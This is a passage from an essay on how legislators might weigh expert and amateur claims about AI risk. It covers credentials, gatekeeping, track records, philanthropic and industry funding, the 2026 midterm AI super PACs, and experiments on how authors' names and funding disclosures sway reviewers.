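Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which premises of the case for dangerous AI he denied, and Caplan (2016) replied point by point. The first premise combined several statements, including that intelligence can serve almost any goal, that AIs are not automatically nice, and that "moral internalism" is false. Moral internalism is roughly the view that anyone who recognises a moral truth is thereby motivated to act on it. Caplan agreed about niceness but found the rest "sufficiently jargony I don't know whether I agree". Asking which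 premise someone denies is a good way to locate a disagreement, and a legislator could use it on any witness. But even Caplan, an academic who enjoys abstract argument, could assess only part of the first premise. Plainer wording would have helped him there, but it would not help with steps that depend on how neural networks learn.

### Who may attempt a hard problem

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, which considers when a person should expect to do something unusually well. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson praised the book in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky* and put its question more sharply, asking when it is rational to act as if you know better than the "leading experts".

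Yudkowsky's answer depends on the incentives the experts face. An amateur cannot expect to predict a 5% change in Microsoft's share price over six months, because traders competing for profit have already taken the easy opportunities. Members of a grant committee, however, lose no bonuses if they neglect an important problem, so an outsider can notice it without being cleverer than they are. This is a good reason to doubt that a field's silence on a subject means its researchers have studied it and found nothing, but it doesn't establish whether a given neglected problem is real.

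*Hero Licensing* (Yudkowsky, 2017), a supplement to the book, turns from incentives to status. It imagines a conversation in 2010, when Yudkowsky had begun to write a Harry Potter story. He tells a critic called Pat that he sees about a 10% chance of extraordinary success, including more reviews than any of the 500,000 other Harry Potter stories on the same website. Pat puts the chance at 0.1%, and asks what fan fiction he has written before, which of the community's awards he can name and which leading authors he has consulted. Yudkowsky calls this "demanding to see my hero license", because he has announced an attempt at something above his social standing and Pat wants proof that he already has that standing.

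A second critic, Maude, disagrees with Pat. Pat knows the world of fan fiction well, and finds it easier to believe that Yudkowsky could contribute to AI safety than that he could write the most popular story. Maude takes the importance of AI very seriously and thinks the reverse is obvious. Yudkowsky says each of them is protecting a hierarchy they respect, so their doubts reflect status much more than the difficulty of the task. Maude first argues that existing researchers already cover the problem, then supposes that funders looked into it and rejected it, and finally that they plan to address it later. Yudkowsky asks where the papers behind these decisions are.

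The story did succeed, with at least 15 million page views by 2014. But Yudkowsky already knew the result when he picked the example, and he wrote both critics' lines. Fan fiction is also an easy case for his view, because readers can find out whether they like a story by reading it, without having to trust the author first. A legislator has to decide about AI before the outcome is known. Yudkowsky also mentions Einstein, who was a patent examiner and had no doctorate until 1905. Einstein's case supports judging the work, but the physicists who judged his could follow the mathematics.

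Pat's one good objection is that Yudkowsky cannot explain his reasons for confidence, and that people with worthless theories of physics also claim to have reasons they cannot explain. Yudkowsky replies that Pat would be just as unpersuaded by someone who was going to succeed, so failing to persuade Pat is not evidence either way. That follows only if Pat is equally hard to convince whether or not the person will succeed. If competent critics accept good ideas even somewhat more often than bad ones, then failing to convince them is evidence against an idea, and failing for twenty years is stronger evidence. By this reasoning, the 2023 conversions of Hinton and Bengio are evidence for Yudkowsky's views, although the long resistance before them was evidence against those views.

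In the same dialogue, Yudkowsky objects that telling people to respect academics does not distinguish economics, where he thinks scholarly standards are relatively high, from nutrition science, where he thinks they are low. He is right that a professorship looks much the same in either field. But he suggests that an amateur who wrongly predicts hyperinflation should read an economics textbook or a lot of economics blogs, which is sensible advice for someone with a single interest and time to study, but not for a busy legislator.

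### Experts in the wrong subject

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, accepts that expertise matters but argues that people look to the wrong experts. Most AI researchers specialise in one branch, such as computer vision or pattern recognition, and have never worked on safety. He compares them to a software developer, who is not necessarily an expert on cybersecurity, and to someone who knows everything about cement but may know nothing about where to put emergency exits.

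Collins and Evans would agree, since they also confine experts' authority to their own specialism. But the comparison with cement helps less in finding the right experts. Investigators have learned from many building fires where exits should go. Nobody has yet lost control of a superintelligence, so people who study the problem full time have thought about it longer than others but have no such experience to draw on.

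People who build AI tend to disagree. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, Ben Goertzel presents his reply to Yudkowsky and Soares as coming "from the Front Lines of AGI Development". His experience, like the NeurIPS researchers' work, is relevant to only part of the argument.

Builders with excellent credentials also contradict each other. Yann LeCun, then a senior researcher at Meta, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for the same breakthroughs. TechSpot's *Godfather of AI says warnings that it's a threat to humanity are "ridiculous"* reports that he called the alleged threat "preposterously ridiculous" a few weeks after Hinton had left Google with a warning. TechSpot also reported that he later told the Wall Street Journal it was "complete B.S." LeCun, Hinton, Bengio and Russell cannot all be right about the danger, so at least one person with impeccable credentials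 is badly wrong. Because LeCun, Hinton and Bengio share the same prize, a legislator cannot use it to choose between them.

People on the same side of the AI risk debate also disagree with each other. *Munk AI debate* sets out the positions in a public debate on whether AI research poses an existential threat. Bengio and Max Tegmark thought superhuman AI might arrive in 5 to 20 years, and that large language models made this reasonable to believe. LeCun, on the other side, accepted a similar period for human-level AI, but said that language models had nothing to do with it and that other research, such as his own, might produce it. His debating partner, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, thought his research would fail too. A legislator who accepted the sceptics' conclusion would still have to decide which sceptic's reasons to believe.

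Disagreement between experts is a strong reason not to treat any one professor's word as decisive. It supports outsiders less than they sometimes suppose, because one of the experts may still be right, and the disagreement gives no reason to think that someone without their training understands the subject better.

Just before he complains about the wrong experts, Yampolskiy says that a lack of formal training in the area should greatly reduce the weight of someone's opinion. He says people listen to oncologists about cancer and ignore business executives and lawyers. Taken literally, that rule would have excluded Yudkowsky, who had no formal training in anything. Yampolskiy also says that people who develop AI have an obvious conflict of interest, and compares them with tobacco companies. Together, these rules are grounds for dismissing nearly any critic. Critics who don't work on AI lack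 training, and those who do are the wrong kind of expert and have careers to protect. That leaves AI safety researchers, most of whom presumably chose the field because they were already worried.

It would be fairer to apply the argument to particular claims. LeCun's opinion that language models have fundamental limits falls within his expertise, so a legislator should give it weight even if she thinks he is no better able than others to judge whether a superhuman system would be safe. The same test applies to safety researchers when they predict how fast the technology will advance.

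### The charge of gatekeeping

Some people who worry about AI regard demands for credentials as gatekeeping, a way for insiders to keep others out of the discussion whatever the merits of their arguments. Yudkowsky's account of hero licences is the fullest version of this charge. Yampolskiy comes close to it when he classes the complaint that AI safety researchers are "non-coders" as a biased objection. He classes the observation that most AI researchers are not worried the same way, although by Goldman's reasoning it was relevant, if weak, evidence.

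*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) is a longer survey that sorts sceptical arguments "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which takes for granted that they are mistaken. It does criticise gatekeeping, but by people who insist that certain abilities belong only to humans and so rule out dangerous machines in advance. The survey is more useful where it answers arguments directly. It quotes a reply to Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars, which says that a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe there. Anyone can follow that exchange without a degree, but to choose between the two comparisons, a listener has to know how far AI companies have got and what precautions they are taking, and for that she again has to ask an expert.

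Someone accused of gatekeeping can answer that the motive doesn't matter if filtering by credentials works. Every field attracts fluent people with detailed theories that are wrong. Suppose 100 people without credentials bring radical warnings to a legislator's office, and 5 of them are right. A staff member who finds 80% of the correct cases and 20% of the incorrect ones convincing will be convinced by 4 people who are right and 19 who are wrong. A much better judge, who finds only 5% of the incorrect cases convincing, will still be convinced by about as many wrong people as right ones. The rarer correct warnings are, the larger the share of convincing people who are wrong.

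A strict credentials rule would have turned all 100 away, including the 5. It makes sense for an office to meet people whose arguments seem good, since a meeting with a crank wastes only an hour. A law based on his theory could do great damage, so it also makes sense to demand more before believing an argument, such as a check by people who know the subject and have no stake in the answer. Defenders of credentials and defenders of arguments could probably both accept this, though many offices get more meeting requests than they have time for.

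People are also poor judges of how well they judge, and legislators have usually never been tested on it. Yudkowsky himself cites a 1997 study by Stanovich and West in which 88% of participants were systematically overconfident. He is encouraged by the other 12% and thinks people can join them through practice. As evidence he reports his latest score on a ten-question test in which he gave a range for each answer that he was 90% sure contained the truth. He missed one, the expected number. But someone whose ranges contained the truth only 70% of the time would do at least that well in about 15% of such tests.

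### Using someone's past claims

Track records offer a way around this difficulty, and Goldman thought they might be the best evidence of expertise. People who distrust credentials often cite the covid pandemic, when some amateurs writing online recommended masks and better ventilation before the US Centers for Disease Control did. The example shows that health agencies can be slow. But a great many amateurs were wrong, and unless someone counts them too, the example is weak evidence of how reliable amateurs are in general.

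The test can count against outsiders as well as professors. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* applies it to Yudkowsky and criticises his early confidence in a fast "take-off", in which AI passes quickly from modest abilities to superhuman ones. It mainly argues that nobody in the early or mid-2000s should have been very confident of this, because the arguments had significant gaps. Supporters had not yet addressed several possible reasons to expect a slower change, and some people moved towards the slower view when others later published those reasons. Since the criticism concerns how confident he should have been at the time, even a fast take-off would not fully answer it. To assess it, readers have to go back to the old arguments, although track records were supposed to spare them that work.

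Even basic facts about someone's track record can be hard to establish. After readers objected to another of the examples used against Yudkowsky, the critic considered dropping it because his words could be read more favourably. Accounts of his early views also conflict. Goertzel remembers Yudkowsky visiting his company in 2000 to persuade its staff to stop building AGI, or at least to think hard about safety. Yet MIRI itself says he founded the institute that same year to speed up the development of AGI. His views may have been mixed or changing, so a legislator who wanted to credit him with an early warning would first have to find out when he gave it.

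## The case that money decides who is heard

People who think that money decides who is heard start from the fact that somebody has to pay for the time it takes to earn a doctorate, check twenty years of a person's predictions, write a briefing for a senator or spend a decade on one neglected problem. They believe that by the time a legislator compares two experts' credentials or arguments, donors and companies have already determined which experts had a salary, an institute and a meeting with her.

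The modest version of this view is that speakers need money to gain access, which few people would deny. The bolder version is that the richer side in a policy dispute usually gets its way. Rich people can try to win such disputes by funding research posts and institutes or by paying for lobbyists and election campaigns. They can also speak up themselves, because audiences listen to the rich.

### Who paid for the study of AI risk

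Early work on AI risk depended on a few wealthy people. The Atkinses funded Yudkowsky's institute from 2000, and Thiel gave it more than $1 million over the following years. In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit Tegmark and Tallinn had helped start the year before. That summer the institute divided about $7 million among 37 research teams, many of them at universities. Musk's money therefore gave people who already had credentials a reason to work on a problem most of their colleagues ignored.

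The largest donor since then has been Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its published grants include $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 and $55 million in 2019 to set up a think tank at Georgetown University that advises policymakers on technology and security. In 2022 it gave about $5 million to the Center for AI Safety, which released the CAIS statement the following May, using paid staff to gather signatures from people who signed for free.

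But donors do not ignore credentials. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about its research. It gave $3.75 million the next year, and said one reason for the increase was that a machine-learning researcher whom others in the field considered outstanding had reviewed a MIRI paper very positively. In this case a credentialed reviewer helped decide where the money went, the reverse of what the bolder version of the view would predict.

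*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes the community that this kind of funding has built. It draws on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how donations and careers can do the most good. The community recruits through web forums and career advice, and produces knowledge through forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. Its members then take jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, where they keep contributing to the debate. Ahmed and colleagues argue that recruitment and research reinforce each other, and that outsiders need to understand this before judging the community's claims.

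The argument that money decides who is heard gives a novice a reason to discount some endorsements, because people who learned about AI risk on the same forums and draw salaries from the same foundation probably did not reach their views independently. It does not show that they are wrong, since charities that fund cancer research also mostly support people who think cancer is important. It also does not explain the most valuable endorsements. Hinton and Bengio did not owe their careers to this philanthropy, and Hinton left a job at Google before giving his warnings.

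### The fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. According to Lazzaro's (2023) summary of the findings, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer was relying on three senators to help him with AI legislation, and all three had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings that Leach studied, also had such a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay for such staff.

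The Horizon Institute for Public Service, then about a year old, ran the fellowship. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, the institute trains people with technical knowledge and helps them find one- or two-year placements. Most of its early fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology.

Critics complained about conflicts of interest. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said the AI industry was placing its own staff where they might write the laws that govern it, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Critics also said the fellows would draw Congress's attention to distant dangers and away from rules that would constrain technology companies now.

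Horizon replied that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it did not screen applicants for ideology. Its supporters add that Congress badly needs people who understand the technology. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, written for potential donors, reports that every fellow who had completed the programme stayed in policy or public service. Supporters would see this as a success and critics as a donor gaining a permanent presence in government.

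Stretton's charge is partly unfair, because Open Philanthropy is a charitable funder, not an AI company, though it was an early backer of OpenAI. Horizon's reply is also incomplete, because a donor can affect what senators hear without screening anyone. If a donor pays for a dozen specialists in advanced AI, and nobody pays for a dozen specialists in how employers use software to reject job applicants, senators will hear more about the first subject, even if every fellow is neutral.

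It is also hard to find out who pays. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, lists about $30 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. The largest was $11.8 million from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. More than half of the total came through charitable funds such as Vanguard Charitable, which can pass on gifts without publicly naming the original donor.

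The fellowship clearly bought access, since a fellow in a senator's office doesn't need to ask for a meeting, but whether it bought influence is much less clear. Blumenthal proposed a licensing system for advanced AI in 2023, which many people worried about catastrophic risk wanted, but nobody outside his office can tell whether he would have done so without the fellow. In September 2026, the House Speaker still showed no interest in broad AI regulation.

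### Companies and the research that policymakers read

Technology companies pay for much more AI research than philanthropists do. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers at the 2023 NeurIPS conference. It also cites a 2020 study by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, who found that a large majority of the computer science professors they examined had worked for a big technology company or accepted its money.

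The most striking example is a 2024 policy article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, in which Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before committing to far-reaching rules. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen had ties to companies that the article did not disclose. One was a vice-president at Meta, and the others had co-founded AI or data companies such as World Labs and Databricks. The article later gained a note that several authors had other affiliations, but the note did not name them.

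A legislator who saw only university affiliations beside the names on the article would have had no reason to check its authors' interests. Experiments on disclosed funding can address whether she would have believed the article less if she had known about them.

The missing disclosures do not make the argument wrong. Casper and colleagues reported no such ties for twelve of the authors, and a professor who starts a company may have held the same opinion beforehand. Casper and colleagues also have a position of their own, since they want governments to start regulating AI companies to obtain better evidence. But the article shows a weakness in relying on credentials. Its authors' professorships were real but gave policymakers an incomplete idea of who was advising them. Bommasani believes conflict-of-interest rules could manage industry's role at NeurIPS, but they would have to be stricter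 than the ones this article followed.

### When the speaker is rich

Rich people don't always need to pay others to speak for them. In July 2017 Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation and that they should regulate it before something went wrong. His wealth and the fame of his companies got him that audience, which few computer science professors could have had that year. But it is hard to find any influence that followed. The states did not pass laws on the catastrophic risks of advanced AI until years later, by which time much else had changed.

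Wealth is probably more useful when its owner uses it to gain a position. In 2023 the United Nations appointed Tallinn to its advisory body on AI and listed his affiliation as the Cambridge centre he had helped to found. He has thought about the subject for many years, so he may have been a reasonable choice. But someone who had thought about it for as long, without the money to help found a centre, would have been harder to notice and to describe on a list of members.

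Wealth can also make people more suspicious of a speaker. Lazzaro recounts that when the Senate began its listening sessions on AI in September 2023, critics objected that it was mostly consulting powerful executives who stood to profit from the technology. The critics distrusted these executives even when the executives said they supported regulation. Listeners can always ask what a rich speaker owns. A professor with no company attracts less of this suspicion, as long as she has disclosed everything.

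### Ministers' diaries

The best available count of who gets meetings comes from Britain, where the government publishes lists of the outside organisations that ministers meet. Using these records, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 AI-related meetings across all departments in the last quarter of 2024 and all of 2025, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The technology ministry held 314 of them, or about five a week, and industry voices there outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings at the ministry, compared with 28 for everyone outside industry combined.

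The authors have a stake in this comparison. They belong to a group that works with ControlAI, which campaigns for binding rules on superintelligence, and they wrote the post to argue that ControlAI deserved more funding. ControlAI had about one ministerial meeting in the period, but it focuses on ordinary members of Parliament rather than ministers. The authors disclose their connection, and anyone can check the government records.

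Ministers have many reasons to meet Google that are unrelated to catastrophic risk, including investment, data centres and the software their departments buy. As lgonza and the co-author acknowledge, such meetings are part of a minister's job and do not prove undue influence. The records also leave out informal contacts and meetings with special advisers, but they strongly support the modest version of the money view. At least twelve AI organisations had hired outside lobbying firms, some two or three at a time, and more than fifty had access to ministers. Few universities or charities can afford to seek meetings on that scale.

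Companies in the United States have to report what they spend on federal lobbying. According to Lazzaro, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million in 2022, 5% more than the year before. That sum covered all their federal lobbying, on issues from taxes to privacy law, and they spent nearly all of it before ChatGPT was released that November. It shows how much they could already spend when legislators turned to AI. It is impossible to say how much of the money helped the companies get heard on catastrophic risk.

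### The 2026 midterms

Elections are a better test because there were two well-funded sides and each race had a loser. Since a 2010 Supreme Court ruling, American companies and individuals have been able to spend unlimited sums on elections through super PACs, committees that may not coordinate with the candidates they support.

The larger network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025. It wants light regulation and one national set of rules that would override state laws (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. By April 2026 the network and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles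 up*, 2026).

The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Its nonprofit arm announced in June that it had raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic gave the nonprofit $40 million in all, according to Gage. Anthropic barred the group from spending this money on elections (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026), though its chief executive, Amodei, gave $1 million of his own to the network.

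Leading the Future raised more, but supporters of regulation spent more on candidates. Gage puts spending by AI-focused super PACs up to 6 November at $27.9 million on the industry side and $44.4 million on the pro-regulation side. The second figure includes not only people worried about extinction but also groups with money from tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors, some of whom object mainly to who controls AI. Stan cites another tracker that gives a total of $79 million across 68 seats.

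These were some of the main contests:

| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | About $15 million for Alex Bores by Public First; over $8.1 million against him by Leading the Future | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) by Leading the Future | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) by Leading the Future | Flint lost |
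| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) by Leading the Future; $612,000 against her by Guardrails Alliance | Buckhout won her primary, then lost |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 by Public First against the Republican incumbent; $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (Democrat) by an allied group | Rutinel won |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) by Public First | Marques won his primary, then lost |
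| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) by a pro-industry group | Collins lost |

The sums come from Stan and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. Other counts of the same races differ. For example, White reports nearly $4.1 million for Graham, but Gage found $3.2 million in official filings.

Leading the Future entered three competitive races in the general election and lost them all. This counts against the view that money decides, but three races are a small sample, and the network backed Republicans in all three in a year when Democrats flipped more than forty House seats.

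Public First backed candidates in both parties with money from the same donors, and the results show how much party mattered. Gage names four Democrats it supported, all of whom won. Of the five Republicans she names, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. If Public First's spending had been decisive, the gap between the two groups should have been much smaller. One of the losing Republicans was Scott Singer in Florida, whose Democratic opponent, Jared Moskowitz, had the support of Leading the Future.

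The same caution applies to groups that claimed perfect records. Tomorrow Together, which set out to punish candidates close to the AI industry, spent against six Republicans, all of whom lost. In *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) call it unclear how strongly AI affected the results, even though they were writing for the Center for AI Safety, which would gain from a bolder claim. They cite a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more voters named corruption and the cost of living.

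Win rates also mislead because a group can raise its rate by backing candidates who are already likely to win. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, boasted of success in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. AI groups did something similar in the primaries. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* showed that Leading the Future's Republican arm spent $747,550 on one Texas candidate and $511,025 on another in races that were never close.

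Spending on a candidate who will win anyway makes more sense as a way to earn a future legislator's gratitude, and perhaps access, than as an attempt to change the result. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that at least seven congressional candidates in the state had received more than $2.8 million in support from AI-linked groups, through advertisements that did not mention AI. Voters therefore learned nothing from the advertisements about the donors' views on AI, though the candidates presumably knew who had helped them.

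### Losing with more money

Bores came second in the most expensive race, although Public First spent nearly twice as much for him as Leading the Future spent against him. He was a member of the New York State Assembly and had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's law on the safety of advanced AI. An early advertisement against him, quoted by WYSU (2026), warned that such laws would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules".

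Leading the Future gained little from Bores's defeat, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026). He had reason to want to believe this, but the network's later behaviour suggests that it also had doubts about the spending. The two networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million unspent. Altman said that October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

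By then the money had become a reason to distrust a candidate. Graham's opponent in South Carolina called her "Data Center Darline". Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI employees objected strongly. On the day of the midterms, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, 40 of them against the industry. Those votes were more about electricity, land and noise than extinction, but they show that the industry could not make itself popular despite its enormous resources.

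Someone who thinks money decides who is heard can answer that a super PAC may work best as a threat that keeps candidates quiet about a subject. Counting wins and losses would not reveal that effect. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor, told Curi that he began giving to candidates open to regulating AI because he feared this effect. He believed crypto money had shaped what most candidates said about crypto in 2024.

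The argument is plausible, but a threat only works while people believe it. In 2024 Fairshake claimed credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat. Two years later the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep him out of the Senate, and he won anyway. As White argues, legislators who feared Fairshake now have less reason to. Eliosoff's own reaction points to another limit, which is that the threat of industry money brought in opposing donors, who had spent $48 million by mid-October.

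The money view explains legislation better than it explains elections. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. Hinton and Bengio publicly supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". This is close to what the bolder version predicts, since the richer side won against two of the most eminent scientists in the field. But other well-known AI professors and several Democratic members of Congress also opposed the bill, so Newsom could cite credentialed people for either decision. He signed a milder AI safety law the following year.

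Companies that want no regulation have an advantage in Congress, where most bills fail and a group can get what it wants just by preventing a vote. Leading the Future, however, wants national rules that would override state laws such as the RAISE Act, so it needs Congress to pass a law. The network says an AI law needs sixty votes in the Senate. In November 2026, after raising more than $140 million, it still lacked those votes and said it was preparing for 2028.

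## Experiments on whether a name changes how a claim is judged

Experiments can measure how much a speaker's standing affects the way people judge a claim, by keeping the claim fixed and changing only the name attached to it. Hearings and elections cannot isolate this effect, because a Turing Award winner and a self-taught writer seldom say exactly the same thing to the same audience. Researchers have run such experiments on scientists, doctors and the general public, and found large effects in some cases and none in others.

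### One paper under two names

The largest effect comes from an experiment in finance. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, wrote a paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Other scholars had cited Smith about 54,000 times and Inoua 42 times. In *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022), a journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name on the manuscript, some only Inoua's and some no name at all. Both men had written the paper, so the editor could show either name without lying. Reviewers could not find a draft online.

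In the cleanest comparison the invitations carried no name, so reviewers agreed to read the paper before they learned whose it was. They sent back 313 reports, with these recommendations:

| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |

The odds that a reviewer would let the paper go forward were about 3.2 times as high with Smith's name on it as with no name, and half as high with Inoua's name. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also agreed more strongly that the information was new and that the data supported the conclusions.

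These reviewers were specialists who could read the whole argument, so by Yudkowsky's reasoning the author's name should have made little difference. The gap was so wide that many of them were probably judging the author as much as the paper.

The name had less effect on whether researchers agreed to review the paper than on how they judged it. In other groups the invitation named an author. Of the researchers who replied, 38.5% agreed to review when it named Smith, 28.5% when it named Inoua and 30.7% when it named nobody, and the difference between the last two figures could easily be chance. The people who agreed to review knowing that the paper was Inoua's were more lenient, so the large penalty his name otherwise brought in the reviews shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Similarly, a legislator who agrees to meet an outsider may already lean towards the outsider's view.

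Huber and colleagues tested only one paper and one pair of names, and the names differed in more than fame, since reviewers may have guessed the two men's nationalities. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) covered all the submissions to a computer science conference on web search and data mining. The researchers randomly split the reviewing committee into a single-blind half, who could see authors' names and employers, and a double-blind half, who could not. Two reviewers from each half assessed each paper.

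Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for those from a top university and 2.10 for those from a top company. The effect for famous authors is about half the size of Smith's advantage. The effect for top companies suggests that an employer's name can help at least as much as personal fame. This is relevant to AI because much of the standing of people like Altman comes from the companies they run.

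Tomkins and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the estimates. Reviewers at this conference bid for the papers they want, and those who could see names bid for 22% fewer papers and favoured top institutions. Some may therefore have ended up with papers by people whose work they already liked. *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* adds that both bidding with names visible and the statistical test can produce a finding of bias where none exists.

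Other experiments have had mixed results. Tomkins and colleagues describe one in which an orthopaedics journal sent reviewers an invented paper under the names of two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. The 119 reviewers who responded were significantly more favourable when they could see the names. In an earlier study of 1,498 economics papers, however, hiding the names made no significant difference for authors at the top institutions. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts labelled as coming from universities and countries of higher or lower status, and found only weak evidence that either mattered. The results may differ because a famous person's name influences reviewers more than a university's does.

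The best-known study is also one of the weakest. Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci resubmitted twelve published papers to the journals that had printed them, using false names and obscure institutions. Editors or reviewers recognised three, and the journals rejected eight of the other nine. But nobody resubmitted the same papers under their original names for comparison, and reviewers disagree widely even when they judge papers under the same conditions, so chance could explain the rejections. If journals accepted one paper in five at random, they would reject at least eight out of nine about 44% of the time.

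Compared with these reviewers, legislators can check much less of an argument about AI, so they have more reason to rely on the speaker's name. But they recognise fewer names, which would weaken a name's effect. Smith was famous to the people reviewing his paper, whereas many legislators would know Musk but have to look up Bengio. The organisers of the CAIS statement allowed for this by listing prizes and textbooks next to the names in their press release.

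### When the reader knows who paid

Experiments on funding in medicine are relevant to the complaint that money buys belief. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues ran the best known, which Darrow (2012) summarised in *When Do Doctors Discount Clinical Trial Results?*. They showed 269 physicians summaries of invented trials of three invented drugs. The 27 versions combined each drug with low, medium or high rigour and with one of three funding disclosures: a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) or none.

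The physicians trusted the more rigorous trials more. But at any given level of rigour, they were less willing to believe a company-funded trial and act on it. This concerned Kesselheim and colleagues, who thought a trial's methods should matter more than its funder. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a reply on the medical journal NEJM's own blog, defended the physicians. A company can leave negative trials unpublished, or compare its drug with a weak alternative, and the summary will still look rigorous. In that case the funder's name is evidence about parts of the work the reader cannot see, which is a good reason for legislators to ask who pays an AI expert.

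But the physicians knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosures, which put them on guard. Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, told 395 Dutch psychiatrists only that the survey was about how psychiatrists evaluate research. The psychiatrists rated the credibility of an invented drug trial at 4.64 out of 10 when the summary disclosed company funding and 4.76 when it did not, a difference that chance could easily explain. Yet when asked directly whether a drug company can influence a study's results, the same psychiatrists rated their agreement at 8.0 out of 10 on average. A trial with general practitioners, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, also found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on their confidence.

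Readers can evidently know that money biases research and still fail to apply this to the article they are reading. That matters for the 2024 policy article that Bommasani and his co-authors published without disclosing several company ties. Even if a footnote had disclosed the ties, a legislator might have believed the article just as much, unless a staff member had pointed them out.

### The public's view of AI scientists

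Americans already distrust AI scientists more than other scientists. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, used national surveys that the Annenberg Public Policy Center ran between 2023 and 2025, each with more than 1,500 adults. Respondents rated scientists on a series of statements from 1 to 5, where a higher score is more favourable:

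| | AI scientists, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 | Scientists in general, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.83 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.62 | 3.56 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.31 | 3.19 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.99 | 2.85 |
| Gap between liberals and conservatives, all statements | 0.28 | 1.32 | 0.85 |

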